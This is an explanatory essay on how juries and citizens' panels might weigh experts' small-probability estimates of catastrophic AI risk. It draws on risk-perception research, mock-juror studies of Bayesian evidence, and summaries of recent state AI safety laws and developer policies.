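# How lay decision-makers weigh expert testimony about rare catastrophic AI risks

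## What would a lay panel have to decide, and what would count as deciding well?

A lay panel is a group of people without specialist training, such as a jury or a citizens' assembly, who hear evidence and then decide a question or give advice on it. The American judge Learned Hand pointed out in 1901 that a jury needs experts because it lacks their knowledge, but then has to choose between experts who disagree. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) reviews what researchers have since learned about how jurors cope. The choice is even harder when the testimony is about powerful AI systems, because some of the people who build them think they could kill a great many people, others think this very unlikely, and there is no series of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a frequency. Most of what is known about how lay people would handle such testimony comes from related fields, chiefly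 experiments with mock jurors and research on how people perceive risk.

### An invented hearing

Suppose a developer has finished a new AI model and asks for permission to deploy it to customers. A panel of ordinary residents will decide. The developer's witnesses describe what the model could do for medicine and business. Then three competent, honest experts, working from the same test results, estimate the chance that deployment leads to a catastrophe within five years. One says 0.01% (one in 10,000), another says 1%, and the third says 20%.

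Before using these numbers, the panel needs to know what risk they describe. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* summarizes the definition in an Illinois law signed in July 2026. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. California and New York use nearly the same wording, and the hearing should too. The definition sets a minimum level of harm but no maximum, so it can cover anything from a bad industrial accident to human extinction.

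People disagree about whether such an event is rare. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, said in September 2026 that it was "not unreasonable" to put the risk of human extinction from AI in the next ten years at 10%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put it above 10%. When reporters asked President Trump about extinction that same week, he said he had no concerns. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) includes all three remarks. But Hinton and Hubinger were talking about all AI over ten years, and the panel has to judge one model. If there are fifty comparable releases in that decade, each with the same independent risk, a 10% total works out to about 0.2% per release. Someone can therefore be very worried about AI and still give a low probability for the model at hand.

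To answer the developer's request, the panel must decide how likely the harm is and how much risk of it is worth running. The likelihood is a matter of fact, though hard to establish. A new test result or an accident elsewhere can show that an expert's number was too low, and a panellist who ignores it has made a mistake. The second decision requires a tolerable-risk threshold, the highest probability of a given harm that a decision-maker will accept in return for the benefits. Two panellists who both believe the 1% figure may still vote differently because they value the possible gains and losses differently, and no experiment can settle which of them is right. Evidence can correct false beliefs about how many people would die or how much good the model would do, but choosing the threshold still requires a value judgement. This is one argument for letting different bodies answer the two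 questions.

### A rule for joining the two answers

Call the probability of catastrophe *p*. Let *B* be the benefit if nothing goes wrong and *L* the loss if something does, both measured against refusing permission. Approval brings *B* with probability 1 − *p* and costs *L* with probability *p*. On average it beats refusal when

(1 − *p*)*B* > *pL*, which is the same as *p* < *B*/(*B* + *L*).

If the model would bring $1 billion of benefit and a catastrophe would cost $49 billion, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%. On average, approval would gain about $995 million using the lowest expert's figure and $500 million using the middle one, but lose $9 billion using the highest. A panel that believed either of the two lower figures should approve. A panel that believed none of them outright would have to combine them, and its decision would depend on the method. It would refuse if it used the plain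 average of the three, which is 7%, but approve if it used the middle value, which is 1%.

The threshold depends heavily on *L*. Holding the benefit at $1 billion gives the following.

| Loss if catastrophe happens | Highest acceptable *p* | Experts' figures that pass |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (about the legal floor) | 50% | 0.01%, 1% and 20% |
| $49 billion | 2% | 0.01% and 1% |
| $490 billion | 0.2% | 0.01% |
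| 8 billion deaths, at $10 million each | about 1 in 80 million | none |

A tenfold disagreement about the size of the harm can matter as much as a tenfold disagreement about its probability. Panellists who argue about whether a 1% risk is "too high" may disagree because they have different catastrophes in mind.

The arithmetic in the bottom row is correct, but it is nearly useless as advice. No expert can distinguish a risk of one in 80 million from one in 8 million, so a panel that followed the rule would refuse almost everything, including systems that nobody seriously fears. Treating extinction as infinitely bad makes the problem worse, because the threshold drops to zero and the panel would have to refuse any system with any conceivable risk, whatever its benefits. The price also leaves out people not yet born, whose claims philosophers weigh very differently. And the rule picks the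 option that does best on average over many gambles, but nobody can repeat a gamble that ends in extinction.

Even with more ordinary losses, the rule cannot settle whether a decision is fair, because it only compares totals. Suppose the $1 billion benefit goes to the developer and its customers, and the $49 billion loss would fall on a city whose residents never use the model. If the chance of that loss is 1%, the rule favors approval, and the residents bear an expected loss of $490 million and get nothing in return.

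The rule also assumes that refusing approval carries no risk. If a rival will release a similar model next month, refusal removes little of the danger, and the relevant *p* is only the probability that approval adds. Anthropic publishes risk reports that assess both the overall risk and this marginal risk, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's safety policy. A panel would have some reason to be wary of the marginal figure, because every developer in a race can say that its rivals would release a similar model anyway.

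### What would count as deciding well

Luck affects how a decision turns out, so a single outcome can't reliably show whether the decision was sensible. The standard test of probability judgements is calibration, which compares the stated probabilities with how often the events occur across many judgements. Events given a 10% probability, for example, should happen about one time in ten. Weather forecasters can be tested this way because they make thousands of forecasts, but the panel makes only one judgement, which is too few to measure its calibration.

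If the panel approves the model and five years pass without a catastrophe, that outcome will do little to show which expert was right. The expert with the lowest risk estimate gave it a probability of 99.99%, and the one with the highest gave it 80%. It was therefore 1.25 times as probable on the first estimate as on the second, a figure called the likelihood ratio. Someone who found the two experts equally credible beforehand should now favour the optimist by only five to four. A catastrophe would favour the pessimist by 2,000 to one, but too late to be of use. Distinguishing a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk would take even longer. If the risk were 1%, a hundred comparable deployments would still have a 37% chance of passing without a catastrophe. It would take about 300 to bring that chance below 5%, and by then the models would no longer be comparable.

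Jury researchers face a milder form of this problem because, as Hans points out, many trials have no single correct verdict to score against. Some juries have found that the weed killer Roundup caused a plaintiff's cancer and others have found for its maker, and one judge who presided over such a trial saw credible evidence on both sides. Researchers have therefore asked judges how they would have decided the cases their juries heard. In the best-known study, from the 1960s, judge and jury agreed in 78% of both criminal and civil trials, and disagreed mostly where the evidence could support either verdict. Hans defends the comparison by arguing that the judge would decide the case if the jury did not. In an AI hearing, an executive at the developer or an official at a regulator would decide instead. If the executive profits from approval, a panel's agreement with that executive would be weak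 evidence that the panel decided well.

Other measures don't require such a comparison, and the simplest is sensitivity to the size of the probability. An experimenter can show the same hearing to separate groups and change only the expert's probability estimate. Approval ought to fall as the estimate rises from 0.01% to 20%. If it hardly changes, the groups are showing probability neglect, which means reacting to how bad an outcome is while giving little weight to how likely it is. Trial research offers modest encouragement, since Hans reports that the strength of the evidence predicts jury verdicts better than anything else researchers have measured. But judging the strength of evidence in an ordinary trial is very different from distinguishing between two small percentages.

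A panel is coherent if its answers are consistent with one another. The chance of a catastrophe through a cyberattack cannot exceed the chance of a catastrophe from all causes combined, and the chance within two years cannot exceed the chance within five. A panel that refuses a 0.5% risk should not approve a 1% risk when the stakes are the same. A coherent panel may still be wrong about everything, but if a panel's answers conflict, at least one of them must be wrong.

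Experimenters can also supply all the inputs to a problem and compare the panel's answer with Bayes' rule, the formula for how far evidence should shift a probability. Suppose one model in 100 has some dangerous capability. This is the base rate, or how common the capability is before anyone considers evidence about a particular model. A test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 models, 100 are dangerous and the test flags 80 of them; it also flags 990 of the 9,900 harmless ones. A flagged model is therefore dangerous in 80 cases out of 1,070, or 7.5% of the time. A model that passes is dangerous about 0.2% of the time. A panellist who hears "the test catches 80%" and concludes that a flagged model is 80% likely to be dangerous has made an error that anyone can check. But this check depends on the experimenter fixing the inputs, and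 experts at a real hearing would dispute every one of them.

Panels could also forecast related events whose outcomes will become known, such as the critical safety incidents reported under the Illinois law. Morrison Foerster notes that developers must report these incidents to the state within 72 hours, and that a state agency must publish an annual summary of them from 2029. A panel could predict next year's count and be scored within months. It is an open question whether skill at forecasting fairly common incidents carries over to an event that has never happened, and a single count would not settle it.

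### Who might sit on the panel

| Panel | How people come to sit on it | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Trial jury | Random summons, then selection in court | A binding verdict on one case |
| Advisory jury | As for a trial jury | A verdict that the judge may set aside |
| Citizens' jury | Random selection, usually one or two dozen people for a few days | Recommendations on a set question |
| Citizens' assembly | Random selection, usually dozens to hundreds of people over several weekends | Recommendations on a broad policy |
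| Elected councillors | Election | Binding decisions, within the powers that higher government leaves them |

These bodies differ in the questions they must answer as well as in size. The civil jury in one Roundup trial had to decide whether the product had more likely than not caused a man's cancer. If the panel in the AI hearing had to decide whether a catastrophe was more likely than not, the developer would win on all three experts' figures, including the 20%. Courts developed that standard for harms that have already happened. Using it to decide whether to grant permission would allow risks that almost nobody would accept.

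Assemblies have more practice with questions about the future, and a few have dealt with digital technology. According to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*, 40 randomly selected residents of Snohomish County, Washington, met over three weekends and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations on how their county should use AI. Hannaert (2026) announced in *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles* that about 65 Brussels residents were due to advise their regional government on sustainable digital policy in autumn 2026. Both are useful precedents for getting ordinary people to work through a technical subject, but neither government was asking its residents whether a particular model was too dangerous to release.

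Councillors are used to making binding decisions. But according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois and California both bar local governments from regulating AI, and New York's law doesn't address whether they can.

### Who decides now

At the end of 2026, the developer in the invented hearing would not need permission from such a panel. In the United States, developers mostly decide for themselves. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommended safeguards, the company's leadership accepted or rejected them, and a board committee oversaw the result. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework whose stated aim is that "the benefits of our models exceed their costs". This is the comparison of *B* with *L*, and the company supplies both values. GovAI reports that some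 decisions that rest on marginal risk also need approval from Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission.

State laws add disclosure requirements. California's SB 53 is in force, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk practices and publish the evidence, while giving government the means to check it. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Only Illinois requires independent audits, which begin in 2028. The auditor will check whether a developer has followed its own published framework, including risk thresholds that the developer chose and that nobody outside the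 company has to find acceptable.

Federal policy is less clear. A June 2026 executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up voluntary government access to the most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days before their release to other trusted partners. It expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the administration finished the framework in August but had not published it by September 10. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, nonetheless calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. A draft Senate bill would go further and let Washington block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Federal officials would then make something like the decision in the hearing.

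Neither the three state laws nor the executive order gives lay people a formal role in deciding on deployment. There seems to be no such role in other countries either, though a small advisory scheme could easily escape notice. The Illinois law lets members of the public report safety incidents but does not let them sue. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang object that evaluators hired by the laboratories and judging against the laboratories' own thresholds cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They propose a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and answer to neither laboratories nor national governments. It would consider the pace of the whole field, a broader question than whether to release one model.

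## How do people respond to a very small chance of a very large harm?

People who accept an expert's estimate of a small probability often don't treat the risk as being that size. Some round it down to zero, and others behave as though it were several times larger. Both kinds of people may sit on the same panel, yet the rule for approving a model assumes that a panellist who accepts a figure of 1% will treat the risk as 1%.

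### Zero, or far too much

McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, asked volunteers to bid real money for insurance against losing $4, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. Average bids stayed near the expected loss (the loss times its probability) at every probability except 1%, where bids split into two clusters, with some people bidding nothing and others bidding much more than the expected loss of four cents. The split persisted when the researchers raised the loss to $40, kept the probability at 1% and ran 50 rounds.

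An average can hide a split like this. With a 1% chance of losing $40, the insurance was worth 40 cents. If half a group bids nothing and the other half bids 80 cents, the average bid is 40 cents, although nobody bid that amount. A panel's average response to an AI risk could likewise look sensible even if some members ignored the risk and others overreacted to it. Practice didn't help, which isn't surprising, since an event with a 1% chance per round has about a 60% chance of never happening in 50 rounds.

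The stakes here were small, but *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports a similar pattern in an insurance experiment with large stakes and very small probabilities. Many people would pay nothing for insurance, while many others would pay a great deal. When participants did not know the exact probabilities, fewer paid nothing and the rest paid more. The probabilities discussed at an AI hearing are extremely ambiguous, so outright dismissal may be less common there than experiments with exact odds would suggest.

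Ignoring a rare risk can be sensible. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, argue that people may reasonably decide that finding out the true probability of a rare event isn't worth the effort. This reason applies less to a panellist, because experts bring the estimates to the hearing. The European Food Safety Authority's *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* cites some evidence that people do not worry seriously about annual risks of one in a million. The legal scholar Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, accepts that one person may do well to ignore such risks, but points out that regulators act for large populations. A risk of one in 500,000 to each of 200 million people means about 400 victims.

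People also tend to judge a repeated risk one occasion at a time. Sunstein cites a study in which 90% of participants said they would not wear a seat belt if the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 per trip. Over 40,000 trips, that adds up to about 1%. A panel that considered each new AI model separately could dismiss a whole series of risks in the same way.

### How much weight a small probability gets

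The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, measured the opposite error. Prospect theory describes how people choose between gambles, and one part of it is a decision weight, *w*(*p*), which represents how much influence a probability *p* has on a choice. It is not a belief. Someone can fully accept that a risk is 1% and still choose as if it were 4%. For losses, they fitted this curve:

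*w*(*p*) = *p*^0.69 / (*p*^0.69 + (1 − *p*)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

For *p* = 0.001, the numerator is 0.001^0.69, or about 0.0085. The bracket in the denominator is 0.0085 + 0.9993 = 1.0078, and raising it to the power 1/0.69 gives 1.0114. The weight is therefore about 0.0084, more than eight times the probability. The same calculation for other values of *p* gives the following.

| Stated probability | Decision weight | Weight divided by probability |
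|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 1.3 |
| 1% | 4.0% | 4 |
| 0.1% | 0.84% | 8 |
| 0.01% | 0.17% | 17 |
| One in a million | 0.0072% | 72 |

The threshold in the hypothetical hearing is 2%, so a panellist who believed the middle expert's estimate of 1% but weighted it as if it were 4% would reject a model that should be approved under the rule. The curve also reduces the relative differences between the experts' estimates. The highest estimate is 2,000 times the lowest, but its weight is only about 150 times as large.

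The bottom three rows deserve little trust. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the curve to the choices of 25 graduate students, never tested a probability below 1%, and described the fit as reasonably good only between 5% and 95%. Below that range, the values come from the formula, not from data. The formula overweights probabilities more and more as *p* shrinks, so it can never produce the zero bids that McClelland and colleagues saw. Tversky and Kahneman warned that very small probabilities may be "either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether". The figure of 72 for one in a million is extrapolated across four powers of ten from the lowest probability they tested, so it is not a finding about people.

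The data were rough even for 1% chances. The typical student thought a 1% chance of losing $200 was as bad as losing $3 for certain, which is 1.5 times the expected loss. For a 1% chance of losing $400, the equivalent certain loss was $14, or 3.5 times the expected loss.

### Risks people have lived with

The students in that experiment read the odds on a screen. Outside the laboratory, people more often learn about a risk from experience, and then they tend to make the opposite mistake. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave one group written odds and let another group sample the options by clicking buttons as often as they liked before choosing. In one problem, people chose between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those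 who had sampled. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap.

Small samples explain much of this. The typical participant clicked about 15 times in total, seven or eight on each button. An event with a 10% chance per click has a 48% chance of not appearing in seven clicks, and someone who has never seen a loss has little reason to fear one.

Nobody has past cases of an unprecedented harm to draw on. A panellist who has used AI every day for years without a disaster may feel that this is evidence of safety, but thousands of harmless conversations provide almost no evidence about whether a new and more capable model could help someone build a weapon. Sunstein notes that people living on flood plains are far less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood, even though floods are familiar to them. Experience will therefore probably lead panellists to underweight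 an AI catastrophe before the hearing starts, while the experts' numbers may push them towards overweighting it. Hertwig's experiment can't show which influence would be stronger, because each group received only one kind of information.

### When the outcome is frightening

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, proposed that people pay less attention to probability when an outcome arouses strong feelings. As Sunstein describes the experiment, participants imagined facing either a $20 penalty or a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and said what they would pay to avoid it. For the penalty, the median answer was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. For the shock, the medians were $7 and $10, so the median payment to avoid a very unlikely shock was 70% of the payment to avoid a near-certain one.

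The electric shock experiment is the most famous demonstration of probability neglect, but its result should be treated with some caution. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated a different experiment from the same paper, in which people chose between a kiss from a favourite film star and $50. In the original, which had 40 participants, 70% preferred the kiss when each prize was offered as a 1% chance, compared with 35% when the prizes were certain. Among 7,218 new participants, the figures were 47% and 51%, a tiny difference in the opposite direction. The entry for the original paper, *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists no other replication attempt. The shock result therefore remains a single old finding from a paper whose other well-known result failed to replicate.

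A rival explanation, from McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010) in *Valuing Money and Things*, is that people neglect probability because the calculation is awkward, whatever they feel. People can easily multiply $20 by 1%, but a shock has no number to multiply.

Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015) tested both ideas with a better design in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*. They asked 82 students what they would pay to avoid each of 12 side effects of a medicine, such as fever or memory loss. The students then chose between medicines with different chances of side effects, and between lotteries in which their own prices replaced the side effects. The two sets of problems were equivalent in money, yet students made matching choices only 55% of the time. When choosing between medicines, 22 students chose as if only the worst outcome mattered and its probability did not, compared with one student when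 choosing between lotteries. Showing half of the students their own prices next to the side effects made no reliable difference, which counts against the awkward-sum explanation.

That is fair evidence that some people stop using probabilities when an outcome is unpleasant, but not that everyone does. Another 25 students still weighed probabilities in the medicine problems, and 35 fitted neither description. The outcomes were also hypothetical and far milder than mass death.

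People cite Sunstein's own experiment for more than it shows. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read a plain description of the cancer and others a gruesome one. When the risk rose from one in a million to one in 100,000, the average payment rose from $71 to $194 with the plain description and from $133 to $241 with the gruesome one. The increase was proportionally smaller with the gruesome description, as Sunstein had predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant. The top answer on the form was "$800 or more", so a student who would pay $100 to remove the smaller risk could not report a tenfold increase.

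His results show more firmly that a tenfold change in a small risk roughly doubled what people would pay. Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman found even less sensitivity when people saw only one chemical-plant risk at a time. If panel members reacted this way, they could hardly respond correctly to the difference between a 0.01% risk and a 1% risk.

### Insensitivity to the number of deaths

People handle the size of the harm badly too. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked participants how many lives a medical research programme would have to save each year to deserve funding. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 when it killed 290,000, although the programme cost the same in both cases. Participants seem to have judged the share of victims saved, so that each life counted for less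 when more people were dying.

Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, attribute this kind of result to two ways of valuing something. People who calculate respond fairly steadily to changes in quantity, while people who go by feeling respond strongly to the difference between nothing and something but only weakly to further increases. A panellist who goes by feeling may react in much the same way to 50 deaths and to 50,000, although the decision rule would set the tolerable risk roughly a thousand times lower for the larger loss.

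In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people to compare three futures: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. But when asked which difference was greater, only 23% chose the one between 80% dying and everyone dying. The share rose to 77% when the researchers told people that humanity, if it survived, would go on to a very long and much better future.

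Going from no catastrophe to one that kills 80% of people adds four times as many deaths among the living as going from 80% to everyone. A person who counts only present deaths is therefore right to judge the first step as worse, and this answer should not be treated as insensitivity. Extinction is distinctly worse mainly for those who care about people not yet born. An expert who says "extinction" and assumes the panel understands it as the loss of the whole future may be talking about a different harm from the one the panellists are judging.

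### Stories with several steps

Experts usually explain a catastrophe estimate by describing how the catastrophe would happen. The details make the story easier to imagine, and they can also make it seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman showed this with professional forecasters in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The typical estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The combination cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, because the suspension occurs whenever the combination does.

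Lay people make a related error when someone gives them the steps separately. If a plaintiff must prove two independent points and each is 60% likely to be true, the chance that both are true is only 36%. Legal scholars dispute whether the plaintiff should then win. *Paradoxes and Probabilities* (Irvine, 2024) reports four studies of how people combine such probabilities. Fewer than 10% of participants multiplied them, and most took something like an average. In one study, participants gave equivalent answers whether a case required two points or four. A short tutorial on probability led more participants to multiply.

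Averaging would badly distort an argument about AI. Imagine that a catastrophe requires five things to happen in turn: the model has a dangerous ability, its safeguards fail, somebody tries to misuse it, outside defences don't stop the attempt, and the damage is great enough to count. An expert gives each step a probability of 0.5, assuming that the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole sequence is

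0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.031, or about 3%.

A panellist who averaged the steps would come away with 50%.

Multiplication can mislead just as badly in the other direction. It gives the right answer only if each probability takes the earlier steps as given, and experts don't always say whether theirs do. Suppose the developer is either careful or careless, with equal probability. If it is careful, every step has a 10% chance, and if it is careless, every step has a 90% chance. Each step taken alone still has a probability of 0.5. But the whole sequence now has a probability of

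(0.5 × 0.9^5) + (0.5 × 0.1^5) = 0.295, or about 30%.

The estimate is more than nine times the earlier one because the steps share a cause, so if the safeguards fail, the other defences are more likely to fail too.

The other mistake is to forget that more than one route may lead to the same harm. The Illinois definition lists three. If each had an independent 3.1% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 9%. In that case, a witness who analyzes a single route and presents its probability as the total risk would leave out about two thirds of that risk.

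Finally, any scenario can be divided into more steps. Adding a sixth step with a probability of 0.5 lowers the estimate from 3.1% to 1.6%, below the 2% threshold. If the new step was already part of one of the other five, the risk has not changed, and the model has gone from unacceptable to acceptable only because someone divided the scenario differently.

### When a strong reaction is reasonable

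Much of this research treats it as a mistake when people's responses don't match the probabilities. *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently* describes how the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues instead asked people to rate 30 activities and technologies on nine characteristics, such as whether exposure is voluntary and whether scientists understand the risk. Many of the ratings were correlated. Later analyses repeatedly found a factor called dread, which combines characteristics such as lack of control, fatal consequences, unfairness and danger to future generations. A second factor, unknown risk, covers hazards that are unfamiliar, hard to observe or slow to cause harm. A third reflects how many people the hazard affects.

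Dread and unknown risk are less stable as factors than textbook diagrams suggest. *Public health crisis as a stress test* found that ratings of COVID-19, mpox and their vaccines did not always group into these two factors. *Credible Threat* reported a similar problem for a coronavirus pandemic and climate change.

*Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception* presents ratings of 1,004 risk sources, including AI, on nine scales of this type. But a single position for "artificial intelligence" would be hard to interpret, because the phrase covers both spelling correction and a model that escapes control. Most research on how people see AI risks concerns everyday uses. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) found that this research concentrates on health, consumer behaviour and finance, and that familiarity, trust and privacy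 influence the results. The catastrophes the invented panel considers would presumably score high on both dread and unknown risk, because they are deadly, involuntary, hard to control and new. Surveys of public beliefs about such catastrophes are separate evidence.

Dread strongly affects how people respond to risk. Sunstein describes experiments comparing nuclear waste, which outrages people, with radon, a natural radioactive gas that doesn't. The outrage affected people's responses about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Sunstein attributes this largely to probability neglect, and thinks experts see the danger more clearly because they attend to the number of lives at stake. According to the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2016), his remedy was to give more power over risk to expert agencies insulated from politics.

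Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) objected in *Fear of Democracy* that fears also express people's values, and that a democracy shouldn't dismiss them as errors. Sunstein (2006) replied in *Misfearing* that cultural differences in fear result from limited reasoning, since people pick up many of their fears from those around them. Kahan and Slovic (2006) answered in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that experts' assessments reflect their worldviews too.

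Each side is right about a different part of the panel's job. Values do not justify a wrong estimate of the likelihood, and a panellist who thinks a model is more dangerous because its maker is greedy and unpleasant needs a reason to connect the two. But the threshold for tolerable risk depends on values, and panellists can reasonably consider several ingredients of dread when they set it. It is reasonable to accept less risk on behalf of people who never agreed to it, or who would get none of the benefit. It is also reasonable to fear 100,000 deaths in one week more than the same number spread over a decade, since a sudden disaster can destroy the hospitals and governments that would otherwise help the survivors.

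Sunstein concedes that when nobody can assign a probability to a risk, people might do well to focus on the worst case. This helps a panel less than it seems to, because refusing a useful model also has a worst case, such as a pandemic that the model would have helped to stop.

A better argument concerns the experts' own fallibility. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates a tiny probability, the chance that the calculation is wrong may be much larger than the probability itself. Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 5% chance that the optimist's analysis is unsound, and that the true risk would then be 1%. The risk is no longer 0.01% but

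(0.95 × 0.01%) + (0.05 × 1%) = 0.06%,

about six times the stated figure. An observer who saw only the panellist's vote could mistake this for overweighting. The adjustment is sound if the 5% is, and to judge that the panellist would need to know how often analyses of this kind have turned out to be wrong.

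## How do jurors use the probabilities that experts give them?

Forensic experts rarely tell a jury how likely the defendant is to be guilty. They are more likely to report, for example, that the defendant's blood type matches blood from the crime scene and that 10% of the population has this type. Jurors must then combine the 10% with the rest of the evidence. This task has a correct answer for any juror who can say how likely guilt seemed before the match, so psychologists have used it to measure how well lay people handle experts' numbers.

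### Bayes' rule with odds

Bayes' rule is simplest with odds instead of percentages. A 20% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 4, because there is one chance that the claim is true for every four that it is false. The rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

*Interpretation of Statistical Evidence in Criminal Trials* (Thompson and Schumann, 1987) gives the example of a juror who thinks a suspect is 20% likely to be guilty, then learns that he shares the criminal's blood type, which 10% of people have. He is certain to match if he is guilty and has a 10% chance of matching if he is innocent, so the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10. Multiplying the initial odds of guilt, 1:4, by 10 gives 10:4, a probability of 71%.

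The probability of guilt depends on a juror's initial estimate as well as the expert's 10%, so the same match would lead other jurors to different answers. Someone who began at 1% should end at about 9%, and someone who began at 50% should end at 91%.

### Most people move too little

In their first experiment, Thompson and Schumann gave 144 students a written account of a liquor store robbery by a man in a ski mask. Police had caught a suspect nearby and found the mask and the money in a trash can. From this account, the students put his probability of guilt at 25% on average. They then read that his hair was indistinguishable from a hair in the mask, and that 2% of people have hair that would match. Their average estimate rose to 63%. Applying Bayes' rule to each student's initial estimate would have produced an average of 93%.

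The match should have multiplied the odds by 50, but the students' move from 25% to 63% multiplied them by only about five. On average, they treated the match as though 20% of people would have matched, instead of 2%.

Thompson and Schumann's second experiment ruled out the possibility that the students in the first experiment had set their starting estimates too high because people avoid the bottom of a scale. This time, 73 students advised a detective who thought a man was 10% likely to be a murderer, and then discovered that the man had the killer's blood type, which one person in 100 has. The detective's estimate should have risen to 92%. The students' average answer was 28%, and even those who thought he should raise his estimate averaged only 43%.

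In her dissertation, *Probabilistic Scientific Evidence*, Goodman (1986) gave 233 students a murder case in which the defendant's blood type matched blood in the victim's apartment. She varied how rare the type was, telling separate groups that it was found in 10%, 5%, 1% or 0.1% of the local population. A control group read that the blood tests were inconclusive and put the chance of guilt at 29%, which can serve as a baseline for the other groups.

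| Share of people with the blood type | Likelihood ratio | Correct estimate, starting from 29% | Students' average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 80% | 34% |
| 5% | 20 | 89% | 40% |
| 1% | 100 | 98% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 99.8% | 47% |

Jurors' estimates rise with the strength of the evidence, but they are much too low and too close together. Evidence a hundred times as strong raised the average estimate by only 13 percentage points.

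Some courts had feared that jurors would give match statistics too much weight. Thompson and colleagues, in *Do Jurors Give Appropriate Weight to Forensic Identification Evidence?*, recount how the Minnesota Supreme Court excluded these statistics altogether for a time, after the legal scholar Laurence Tribe argued that jurors would misuse them. Most experiments since then, including one by Faigman and Baglioni in 1988, have found that jurors underuse such statistics. *Statistics in the Jury Box*, a mock jury study of mitochondrial DNA evidence, also found that jurors were not generally too impressed by it.

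An AI panel that behaved like these students would respond too weakly to new test results, whether alarming or reassuring. But the experiments probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. The students worked alone from short written summaries and could not question anyone. The "correct" answers above also apply Bayes' rule on the assumption that the laboratory never makes a mistake, so a juror who doubts the laboratory should revise their estimate less than those answers suggest.

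### Two ways to misread a match

Some people make more specific mistakes that averages conceal. Thompson and Schumann named two of these mistakes after the lawyers who had made them in conversation. A prosecutor told one of the researchers that if 10% of people share a blood type, a matching defendant has a 90% chance of being guilty. This mistake, the prosecutor's fallacy, confuses the chance that an innocent person would match with the chance that a matching person is innocent. In their counterexample, every lawyer owns a briefcase, and so does one person in ten overall. A man with a briefcase is not 90% likely to be a lawyer, because so many briefcase owners have other jobs.

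A defence attorney made the opposite mistake, known as the defence attorney's fallacy. He considered the match almost irrelevant because about 10,000 people in a city of a million would have a blood type found in 1% of the population. The 10,000 figure is correct, and if the police had picked the defendant's name at random from the telephone book, he would be only one of 10,000 equally good suspects. But the match would still have made his guilt 100 times as likely as before. In most trials, there is also other evidence against the defendant that does not apply to the other 9,999.

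In the robbery experiment, 13% of the students gave exactly 98% as their final estimate, the answer that the prosecutor's fallacy produces from a 2% match rate. Another 12.5% did not change their estimate, which is consistent with the defence attorney's fallacy. The 13% may include some students who reasoned correctly, because a student who started at 50% should have finished at 98%. But when the researchers asked for explanations, the students who answered 98% commonly gave fallacious ones.

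The wording of the match rate made a large difference. Half of the students read that there was "only a two percent chance" of the match if the defendant were innocent, and 22% of them committed the prosecutor's fallacy. The other half read that 2% of people would match, or about 20,000 in a city of a million, and only 4% committed it.

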